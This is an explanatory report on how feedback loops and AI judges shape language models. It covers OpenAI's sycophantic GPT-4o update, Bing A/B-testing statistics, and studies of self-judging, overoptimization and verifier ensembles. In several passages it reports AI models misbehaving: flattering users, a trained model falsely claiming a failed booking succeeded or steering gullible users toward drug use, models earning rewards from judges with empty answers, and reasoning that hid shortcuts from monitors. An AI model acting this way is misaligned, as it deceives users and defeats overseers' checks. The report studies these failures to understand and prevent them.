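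The restored version, from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the late March update was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose recent gains in math, science and coding. Restoring the previous version is a limited remedy when the loop has accepted the same kind of error for more than one round.

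### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI states the failures of its review as facts. It had no release test for sycophancy, its A/B test did not measure the problem in enough detail, and it overruled the testers who had doubts. It is less certain about what went wrong in training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer postmortem, says flatly that OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback". The postmortem gives an "early assessment" that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI believed these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

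Adding a signal can have this effect even if the original signals stay the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the original signals and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w and 0.6 + 0.9w. Training favors the candid answer if w is below 0.5 and the flattering answer if w is above 0.5.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to conversations that users liked. A direct test would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal and compare the two. The signal is a likely cause, but neither postmortem reports such a comparison, so how much it contributed is unknown.

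OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let interested users try some updates early. It also changed its acceptance rule so that problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could block a release even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. That rule could have stopped HH. It will presumably also hold back some good updates, because testers can dislike a harmless change of tone.

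The pressure to raise usage remained. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Why people approve of advice that doesn't help them

A person who clicks thumbs-up has usually just read the answer and hasn't yet acted on it. The click can reflect whether the answer was clear, pleasant or welcome, but bad advice may take weeks to cause trouble. The user may also be unable to see a mistake, as when an assistant reports doing something it didn't do. Ratings also leave out some of the people an answer affects, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology because a chatbot persuaded the user not to make one.

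Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice of this kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the writer's behavior. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsing replies, compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

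| Outcome | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Live chat about own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the adviser that made them more certain of themselves and less willing to make amends, and they expected to return to it. Half of the participants in the second experiment were told that a person had written the reply. They rated it more highly than those who were told it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly change how much the flattery affected participants' judgment.

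The experiments probably overstate how much flattery changes people's minds compared with balanced advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both chatbots in the live chats were therefore biased, and some of the difference in how participants responded came from the criticism. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because the endorsing reply contradicted the forum's verdict. All three experiments measured people's intentions just after the advice, and none tracked what they did later.

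The preference for the endorsing adviser matters most for an improvement loop, because OpenAI's A/B test measured ratings and return visits, and the endorsing version would have scored higher on both.

### What a model learns from approval

People's reactions influence a model more when a company trains on them repeatedly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in such a loop with simulated users, a small minority of whom were gullible. In each round the model held thousands of conversations, a second model playing the user rated the answers, and the researchers trained the first model on the best- and worst-rated ones. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with ordinary safety training.

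In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, which were the easiest to recognize, but the incentive to hide the error remained. The model learned to discourage bookings more often, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

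In a scenario resembling therapy, the model encouraged drug use or violence only in the gullible minority of users, whose messages suggested that they would welcome it. A model trained this way scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Users often reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, whereas the model usually knows nothing about a paid rater and can learn only what works on raters in general. Training on the opinions of paid raters therefore carries less risk of this kind of targeting.

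The booking result depends less on how realistic the simulated users were than the therapy result does, because anyone who can't see an error may approve of an answer that hides it.

### Bing's better numbers from worse results

Search engines had the same problem long before chatbots. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave one group very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked more useful next to bad results. Both measures related to long-term goals of Bing's executives, who wanted a larger share of searches and more revenue, but a loop that accepted changes that raised these measures would have kept the bug.

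The researchers dealt with this by splitting the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test can't measure a change's effect on the number of users, because the experimenter decides how many go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since extra queries may mean that the first ones failed, while fewer may mean that the person gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied enough to come back. Bing made it a key part of the score for experiments. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's chapter *Introduction and Motivation* explains that Bing still counted revenue, but weighed it against sessions per user and other measures of people's experience.

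This solution suits search better than conversation. People who get bad search results have a reason to try another search engine, so returning is a reasonable sign of satisfaction. With a chatbot, users may also return because its advice flatters them. HH did well on daily return, and Bing's improved measure would probably have favored it too.

### How many users a test needs

Even a well-chosen measure is useful only if the test includes enough people to detect a change in it. A common rule for the number in each group is

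n = 16 × variance / difference²

where the variance describes how much the measure differs from user to user and the difference is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 comes from two conventional choices. If the change does nothing, the test should report an effect only 5% of the time, and if the difference is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time.

Suppose 5.00% of users do something desirable, such as subscribing, and a company wants to detect a rise to 5.05%. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), which here is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The difference is 0.0005. Each group therefore needs

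16 × 0.0475 / 0.0005² = 3.04 million users

and the whole test needs about 6 million. Detecting a rise to 5.5% would take only about 30,000 per group, because a difference ten times as large requires a hundredth as many people. The preference for flattery is larger still, and Cheng and colleagues detected it with 800 people in the live chats.

Rare harms are much harder to detect. For an outcome with a small rate r, the variance is close to r. If the change raises the rate by a fraction d, the difference is rd, and the rule becomes roughly

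n = 16 / (r × d²)

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the equivalent of 560,000 people. Many of them would have had these symptoms anyway. An update that raised the rate by a tenth would add about 56,000 people, but a test would need about 2.3 million users in each group to detect the increase. OpenAI would also have to search conversations for signs of distress, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was not yet doing in the spring of 2025.

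Averages also dilute a harm that falls on a few people. If an update affects only 2% of users, the average effect across all users is a fiftieth of the effect on that group. Detecting it in the average then takes about 50², or 2,500, times as many people as a test within the group, assuming the measure varies about as much in both. Studying the group directly would require far fewer people, even counting the 50 users the company must screen to find each member. But the company has to know beforehand which users are vulnerable, and a model trained on their feedback may learn to recognize them before the company does.

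### Effects that change over time

Adding more users can't make up for ending a test too early. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave Bing users a very bad experience. Three months after the experiment, those users still hadn't fully returned to their earlier behavior. A one-week test would have missed most of that effect. A longer test isn't always more precise, though. For sessions per user, differences between users grew so quickly over a month that the margin of error hardly shrank.

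Other effects fade, as when people click on a new feature out of curiosity and then ignore it (a novelty effect). A team can check for this by looking only at new users, who never used the old version. However, Kohavi and colleagues warn that most apparent trends in the first days of an experiment are noise. The average from one day is about 4.6 times as noisy as the average from 21 days, so even if a change does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected at the end. A team that stops when an early result looks good will accept many useless changes.

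Novelty may have helped HH, since lavish praise may be more pleasant on the first day than on the tenth. But the quick complaints came from the most vocal users, and most users may have still liked the model.

### Many small changes

A loop like Karpathy's tries about a hundred changes in a night. If each change needed a separate test on 6 million users, the tests would need 600 million people, more than the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Companies can put the same person in several tests at once, but then they have to watch for interactions between changes, which OpenAI suspects happened here.

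The alternative is to run smaller tests and accept more errors. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculated that if one idea in ten works, about 22% of statistically significant improvements are false. This matches the precision formula, which gives 78% for p = 0.10, s = 0.80 and f = 0.025 (half of the 5%, since only false results in the favorable direction count). If the company uses a quarter of the required users, the chance of detecting a real improvement falls to about 29% and precision to 56%. The improvements it does detect will also look better than they are, because with so few users an estimate has to be at least 1.4 times the true effect to count as significant.

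Small harms can accumulate undetected when each change is tested separately. Suppose the rate of a harm starts at 0.07%, and a loop accepts 20 changes that each raise it by 1% of its current value. Detecting the effect of one change would take about 230 million users per group. Together, the 20 changes raise the rate by 22%, which a test of the final version against the original could detect with about half a million users per group.

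## Model-based judges: language models trained on their own verdicts

A language model can judge a candidate in seconds, whereas an A/B test can require millions of people. It can also assess work that no simple program can check, such as an essay or an informal argument. Developers therefore use language models to choose among answers and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Some also train a model on its own verdicts, with no outside information about which answers are right.

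### A model that grades its own puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of training with training on perfect verdicts. The researchers used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight. But then Ben's statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. Each additional person doubles the number of possible answers, so a puzzle with eight people has 256. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a program can give perfect verdicts by comparing answers with it.

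Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about four billion parameters. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each puzzle with two or three people.
2. The same model, now prompted to act as a critic, judges each answer 16 times.
3. If at least 60% of the verdicts call an answer correct, it becomes a good example. If at least 60% call it incorrect, it becomes a bad example. The procedure discards the rest.
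4. Training on pairs of good and bad examples makes the model more likely to write the good answer relative to the bad one. This method is known as direct preference optimization (DPO).

In the comparison runs, the perfect checker labeled the answers instead. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved by models of three sizes. Each puzzle involved two to eight people.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Perfect checker |
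|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

Training on its own verdicts gave the 4B model 62% of the improvement it got from training on perfect verdicts. The figure was 13% for the 1B model and 16% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another company. The Gemma results in the "own verdicts" column are somewhat inflated because they are the best of four voting thresholds. At the other three thresholds, the 1B model ended up worse than it started.

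In the version with revision, the model also writes feedback on its answer and tries again, up to four times. When it rejects one attempt and accepts the next, the two become a training pair. With revision, the 12B model achieved 87% of the improvement that the perfect checker produced. However, the perfect checker's runs don't seem to have included revision, so they may understate what perfect verdicts could achieve. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4B model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong answers but made 12 correct ones wrong. For the 1B model, the two numbers were nearly equal.

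A second stage of training on puzzles with four or five people brought the 4B model to 44.8% with its own verdicts and 53.3% with perfect ones. Accurate verdicts mattered more in the second stage than in the first. A model that used its own verdicts in the first stage and perfect ones in the second also reached 53.3%, while the reverse order gave at most 48.0%.

Self-judged training mostly made the model more consistent. After three rounds on the easier puzzles, its accuracy with one try rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it could solve at least once in 32 tries stayed at about 78%.

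### How wrong verdicts weaken training

Qi and colleagues also tested the judges on 100 answers, half of them correct.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted (of 50) | Incorrect answers accepted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 16 | 15 |
| 1B, after one round | 18 | 11 |
| 4B, before training | 26 | 21 |
| 4B, after one round | 31 | 9 |

Before training, the 1B judge failed to accept 34 of the 50 correct answers. Such false rejections do little harm in a loop that can keep sampling, but this one stops after eight answers. If only one of the eight is correct, the 1B judge accepts it about a third of the time. Otherwise the model has no correct answer to imitate for that puzzle, and it may be trained to avoid the one it found. The 4B judge was only slightly more accurate overall (55% against 51%), but it accepted far more of the correct answers. Qi and colleagues think this is an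 important reason the 4B model gained more from training.

False acceptances matter too. Take one correct and one incorrect answer to the same puzzle, and let s and f be the chances that the judge accepts each. The pair teaches the right lesson with probability s(1 − f) and the opposite lesson with probability f(1 − s). For the untrained 4B judge these are 0.30 and 0.20, so 60% of such pairs point the right way. For the 1B judge it is only 52%. If each wrong pair cancels a right one, the 4B model keeps about a fifth of the useful signal and the 1B model about a twentieth. (This assumes that errors on the two answers are independent and that the judge rejects every answer it doesn't accept.)

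After one round of training, the 4B judge would order 88% of its pairs correctly. But a second round on its own verdicts added only 2.6 points, while a second round with perfect verdicts added 12.5. The remaining errors may have been mostly on the answers that were most useful for training.

### Errors that repeated votes don't remove

Asking a judge again helps only if its errors vary, and a model that judges its own answer may repeat the misunderstanding behind a mistake. On one sample of puzzle answers, a single verdict from the 4B model was right 57% of the time on average. If its errors were independent, 16 verdicts combined under the 60% rule would be right about two-thirds of the time. On the sample in the table above, the combined verdicts were right 55% of the time. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model mostly repeated its mistakes. Votes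 from different judges can help more if those judges make different mistakes.

A judge may also prefer answers written in its own style. In a loop, that preference could reinforce itself, because the model would train on answers in that style and then produce more of them. The effect of this preference is hard to separate from that of errors the judge and generator share. Either could explain, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble catching its own errors.

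The wording of a judge's instructions affects its accuracy. Gemma 27B judged between 68% and 90% of 60 puzzle answers correctly, depending on which of four prompts it received. The prompt written specifically for these puzzles gave the lowest accuracy.

The second is the wording of the answer. One kind of learned judge, an implicit reward model, scores an answer y to a question x by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

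score = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model after it, and β is a constant. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that raising this score for one answer can leave the score of another answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. The paper compares this implicit design with one that computes the score from the model's internal representation of the answer. The implicit design was generally less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers but did as well or better on questions from new subjects, so its weakness is specific to changes in wording.

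Judges that compare two answers can also favor one position, such as the first. A common remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and keep only verdicts that agree. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model judge each answer separately.

### Empty answers that earn approval

During one training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, a model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many were only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge had the correct answer and only had to compare each response with it, yet it rewarded these responses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) then tried ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often several judges accepted them.

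| Judge | Average over all tests (%) | Worst single test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.1 | 2.9 |

A larger judge didn't necessarily accept fewer empty answers. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of them on average, far fewer than the 72B version. Having the 7B model reason step by step and vote raised its acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the 72B judge's prompt lowered its rate on the same problems from 87.6% to zero, and on two sets of more general questions from 51% to 5% and from 62% to 50%. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it, then compares its own solution, instead of the empty answer, with the reference.

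To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labeled them incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The repaired judge still agreed with people as often as GPT-4o did. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples, so the repair also worked on similar empty answers outside the training data.

Some newer judges still accept trick responses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two open models released this year on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening brace as the correct answer on 84.7% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 kinds of trick response on at most 1.5% of them. So the failure is avoidable, but a developer can't assume that a recent model is free of it.

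Whether training exploits a flaw depends on the model in training as well as the judge. Lyu and colleagues define the exposure of a trick as

exposure = N · q · f

where N is the number of answers per training step, q is the share of answers that use the trick, and f is the chance that the judge accepts it. Exposure is the number of rewards the trick can expect to earn per step at the start. In all 12 main runs in which a trick took over, the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. It was the trick the judge accepted most often in only six.

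The untrained model produced these tricks only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them in an earlier stage of training. Zhao and colleagues had not needed to do this, possibly because phrases like "Thought process:" often begin answers.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well it resisted tricks. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was fooled by a trick in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was fooled in one run. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, and the other accepted it on 13%.

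Tricks came to dominate the model's answers only when it trained on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, a trick that the judge accepts may be the group's only success, so the method reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as it would on an easy problem.

### Convincing wrong answers

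A judge can also accept a wrong answer because it looks right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on grade-school word problems against fixed judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the solution.

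Wang tested 12 pairings of a model and a judge. The judge accepted more answers as training went on in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance rates, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. With the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model still showed no clear gain, so the judges may not be why it failed to improve.

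Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges accepted fewer of the smaller model's wrong answers, both before training and late in training. Between those two points, the share accepted rose from 45% to 99% for the judge with 1.5 billion parameters, from 27% to 86% for the one with 3 billion, and from 16% to 47% for the one with 7 billion.

Judges that read a model's reasoning face a related problem. Google found that penalizing a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning made it mention them less often, but this did not show that it took fewer shortcuts.

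### When more optimization makes answers worse

In Wang's experiments, accuracy hardly improved at any point. With a better judge, quality often rises first and then falls as the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. This is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model, which scores answers, as a substitute for true quality. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimized answers against the imitations, and tracked the scores from both the original and the imitations.

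They measured the amount of optimization by how far the new distribution of answers, π, had moved from the original, π₀. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses this as

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum covers all possible answers y. It is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new model's answers have become, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, provided that no scores tie. That is about 3.6 for 100 answers and 8.2 for 10,000.

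Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. When the loop picks the best of n answers, the gain in true reward follows

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the learned judge. The slope is a − 2bd, so true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls, returning to its starting value at d = a/b. Take a = 1 and b = 0.25 as an illustration. The peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. With 10,000 answers, the gain is only about 0.81, although the learned judge gives the winner a higher score than ever.

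For reinforcement learning, the term b·d becomes b·log d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also reports that reinforcement learning takes more KL divergence than choosing the best of n answers, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Penalizing KL divergence did not measurably improve the true reward achievable at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

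A newer study adds the amount of training data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K is large enough, only more data helps, and it helps slowly. Doubling log M means squaring M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a million.

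### A good judge that stops helping

A judge that improves a model on one task can harm it on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, using Google's Gemini models as judges. For each question, the model wrote four answers, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, one model's accuracy rose by 9.6 points on the questions used for training and 8.0 points on new ones.

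The same recipe failed on MMMU, a test covering 30 subjects. Across six combinations of model and judge, average accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on new ones.

The drop is small for a test of 200 questions, and two of the six combinations improved. Perfect verdicts raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 points on new ones, so most of what the models learned didn't carry over. The judge's errors seem to have turned a small gain into a small loss. Lin proves that a reversed pair initially pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction to the correct pair, which is why such errors are so harmful in DPO.

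Lin's partial remedy is to keep only the pairs in which the judge is highly confident about the preferred answer. This changed the average result on new questions from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.0, and it beat unfiltered training in all six combinations. In one combination, stricter filtering raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 52% to 87%. Selecting pairs with a wide difference between the two scores lowered that share to 47%, since a wide difference may only mean that the other answer was terrible.

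### Training better judges

A model that can't find a mistake unaided can often find it when given a correct solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this to train a judge without human reviews. One copy of the model receives the problem, an attempt and the reference solution, and produces a verdict with feedback. A second copy receives only the problem and the attempt, and learns to match the first copy's output. Training also rewards the second copy for correct verdicts. After training, it works without reference solutions.

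Wu and Raghunathan tested this judge in a loop where Qwen3-8B revised its answer after each rejection, for up to 20 rounds. On hard mathematics problems, the final success rate was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained copy. On science questions that the model had never solved in earlier sampling, the rates were 21.0% and 2.1%, respectively. The untrained judge's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. When the two judges accepted the same share of answers, those the trained judge accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

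The judge's feedback also helped train the solver, the model that writes the answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping, training with this feedback raised first-attempt accuracy on hard problems from 36.7% to 47.7%, without the judge at test time. A version in which the solver gave itself feedback, without reference solutions, did nearly as well on first attempts. But both versions still based the reward on comparing final answers with known ones. Self-Trained Verification therefore needs reference solutions to train the judge and known answers to train the solver.

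Learning to judge can also make a model better at solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three Qwen2.5 models were trained only to judge their own mathematical answers, yet they solved about as many problems as copies trained to solve them. The 7B model trained to judge averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks, against 38.9% for its counterpart, and its answers were about a quarter as long.

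Training on solutions was less useful for judging. It barely changed the 1.5B model's judging accuracy and lowered the 3B model's. The 7B model was an exception, gaining 4.4 points from training on solutions and 5.0 from training on judging. Chen and colleagues also rely on an external source of correct answers, because a program labels every attempt by comparing it with a reference answer.

How much learning to judge helps a model solve problems may depend on what it can already do. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99% accuracy but never produced a valid route itself. Chen and colleagues discarded problems on which every attempt failed, so their models learned to judge only problems the models could sometimes solve.

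## Combining verifiers and keeping one unseen

Model-based judges are fast but easy to fool, while trials on real robots or real users are slow but closer to the intended goal. A loop can use both so that each catches some of the other's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the verifiers make different mistakes and how much the proposer learns about the verifier that makes the final decision.

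### Cheap checks first

In staged evaluation, every candidate goes through a cheap check, and only the survivors go on to a more expensive one. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends three tiers:

1. Validation checks whether the program compiles and is safe and permitted to run.
2. Verification runs tests to check that the program gives correct results and respects the problem's constraints.
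3. Performance evaluation measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed.

If the cheap check costs c₁ and passes a fraction a of candidates on to a check that costs c₂, the average cost per candidate is

c₁ + a·c₂

A one-second check that passes a fifth of candidates on to a ten-minute check cuts the average from 600 seconds to 121.

The guide advises giving a program that fails validation a score such as −10,000, so that AlphaEvolve ignores it. A program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8 instead. It isn't ready to use, but partial credit keeps it available as a parent that the search may be able to build on.

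An early stage can also be a shorter version of the full test. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026), which uses a loop to improve an optimization algorithm, first runs each candidate for 500 iterations on small problems. Only candidates in the top 20% of those tried so far go on to 1,000 iterations on the full set. A component that helps only on large problems would probably fail the first stage.

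Loops rarely detect such false rejections, because they never fully test the candidates they discard. *EvoAlloc* (2026) looked for them by fully evaluating a random sample of the candidates that its early stage had discarded or stopped. Over five runs per benchmark, this recovered six candidates that beat the best score so far on an AIME-based benchmark, and at least 15 on a circle-packing problem. Luck may explain some of the AIME results, but it is less likely to explain the circle-packing results, because a program can measure each solution directly.

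### Requiring every check to pass

Suppose 1% of candidates are good, and three checks each pass 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, with independent errors. The table shows the results under different acceptance rules.

| Rule | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Acceptance precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| All three must pass | 73% | 0.1% | 88% |
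| At least two must pass | 97% | 2.8% | 26% |
| At least one must pass | 99.9% | 27% | 4% |

Requiring all three checks nearly eliminates false acceptances, but false rejections rise from 10% to 27%. A loop with this rule needs about 137 candidates for each good one it accepts, compared with 111 for a single check. If each candidate takes a week to produce, the two-of-three rule may be the better choice.

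An extra check can discard good work without raising precision, for example if it passes half of the good candidates and half of the bad ones.

### When two checks share their mistakes

The benefit of a second check depends heavily on independence. Suppose two checks each pass a bad candidate with probability f, and the correlation between their errors is r. Each error has variance f(1 − f), so the covariance is r·f(1 − f), and the probability that both checks pass the candidate is

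f² + r·f(1 − f)

With f = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09r, so bad candidates pass both checks 1% of the time if r = 0, 5.5% if r = 0.5 and 10% if r = 1. The second check catches 90% of the bad candidates that the first one missed if r = 0, 45% if r = 0.5 and none if r = 1.

For good candidates, however, correlation between the checks is helpful because fewer are rejected. If each check passes 90% of them, both pass 81% when their verdicts are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 90% when they are perfectly correlated (r = 1). The ideal pair of checks would therefore agree about good candidates but miss different bad ones.

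*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation for a panel of nine language models. The average between pairs of judges was 0.39. At that value, two checks that each pass 10% of bad candidates would together pass 4.5%. The number of independent judges to which k correlated ones are equivalent is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The nine models are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than three. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of these cases, the models wrongly chose the label "contradiction", so a majority vote could not have corrected them.

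### Similar solvers and verifiers

A verifier can also make the same mistakes as the model whose work it judges. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The verification gain was largest across families and smallest when models judged themselves.

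The researchers also measured similarity directly for 12 of the models by converting each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and calculating how closely two models' solutions matched. In 108 pairings across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain was smaller. Within families, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from similar models, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend. These are correlations, and models with similar solutions may be alike in other ways, such as ability, but the results fit what the formula predicts when errors overlap.

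Training models to reason strengthened this pattern, making the Qwen models better at judging other families' answers but more likely to accept their own wrong ones. This is possibly because these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A wrong answer from Qwen3 has often already passed a check by the same model, so a second check is unlikely to catch the mistake.

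### Weighting many weak verifiers

When verifiers differ in accuracy, counting their votes equally wastes information. Weaver, introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, gives more weight to the verifiers it estimates to be more accurate. It converts each verifier's scores into acceptances and rejections and drops the least informative verifiers. It then estimates s and f for each remaining verifier, mostly from answers that haven't been labeled correct or incorrect.

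Weaver does this by looking at how often the verifiers agree. If a share p of answers is correct and the verifiers' errors are independent, verifiers i and j both accept an answer with probability

p·s_i·s_j + (1 − p)·f_i·f_j

If a fraction p of answers are correct, and verifier i accepts correct answers with probability s_i and incorrect ones with probability f_i, then it accepts an answer with probability p·s_i + (1 − p)·f_i. Weaver can measure acceptance rates without an answer key, and it searches for the values of s_i and f_i that fit them best. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by s_i/f_i, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − s_i)/(1 − f_i). For example, an acceptance from a weak verifier with s = 0.6 and f = 0.5 raises the odds by only a fifth.

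The researchers used 33 open models as verifiers to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. The table shows the average success rate across four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Way of choosing an answer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
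| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver reduced the selection shortfall to 4.2 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for taking the most common answer. But it needed about 35 exaFLOPs (35 billion billion calculations) to judge the answers to one question. The researchers trained a much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and used about 1 exaFLOP, which is 97% less, although the paper also gives the reduction as 99.97%.

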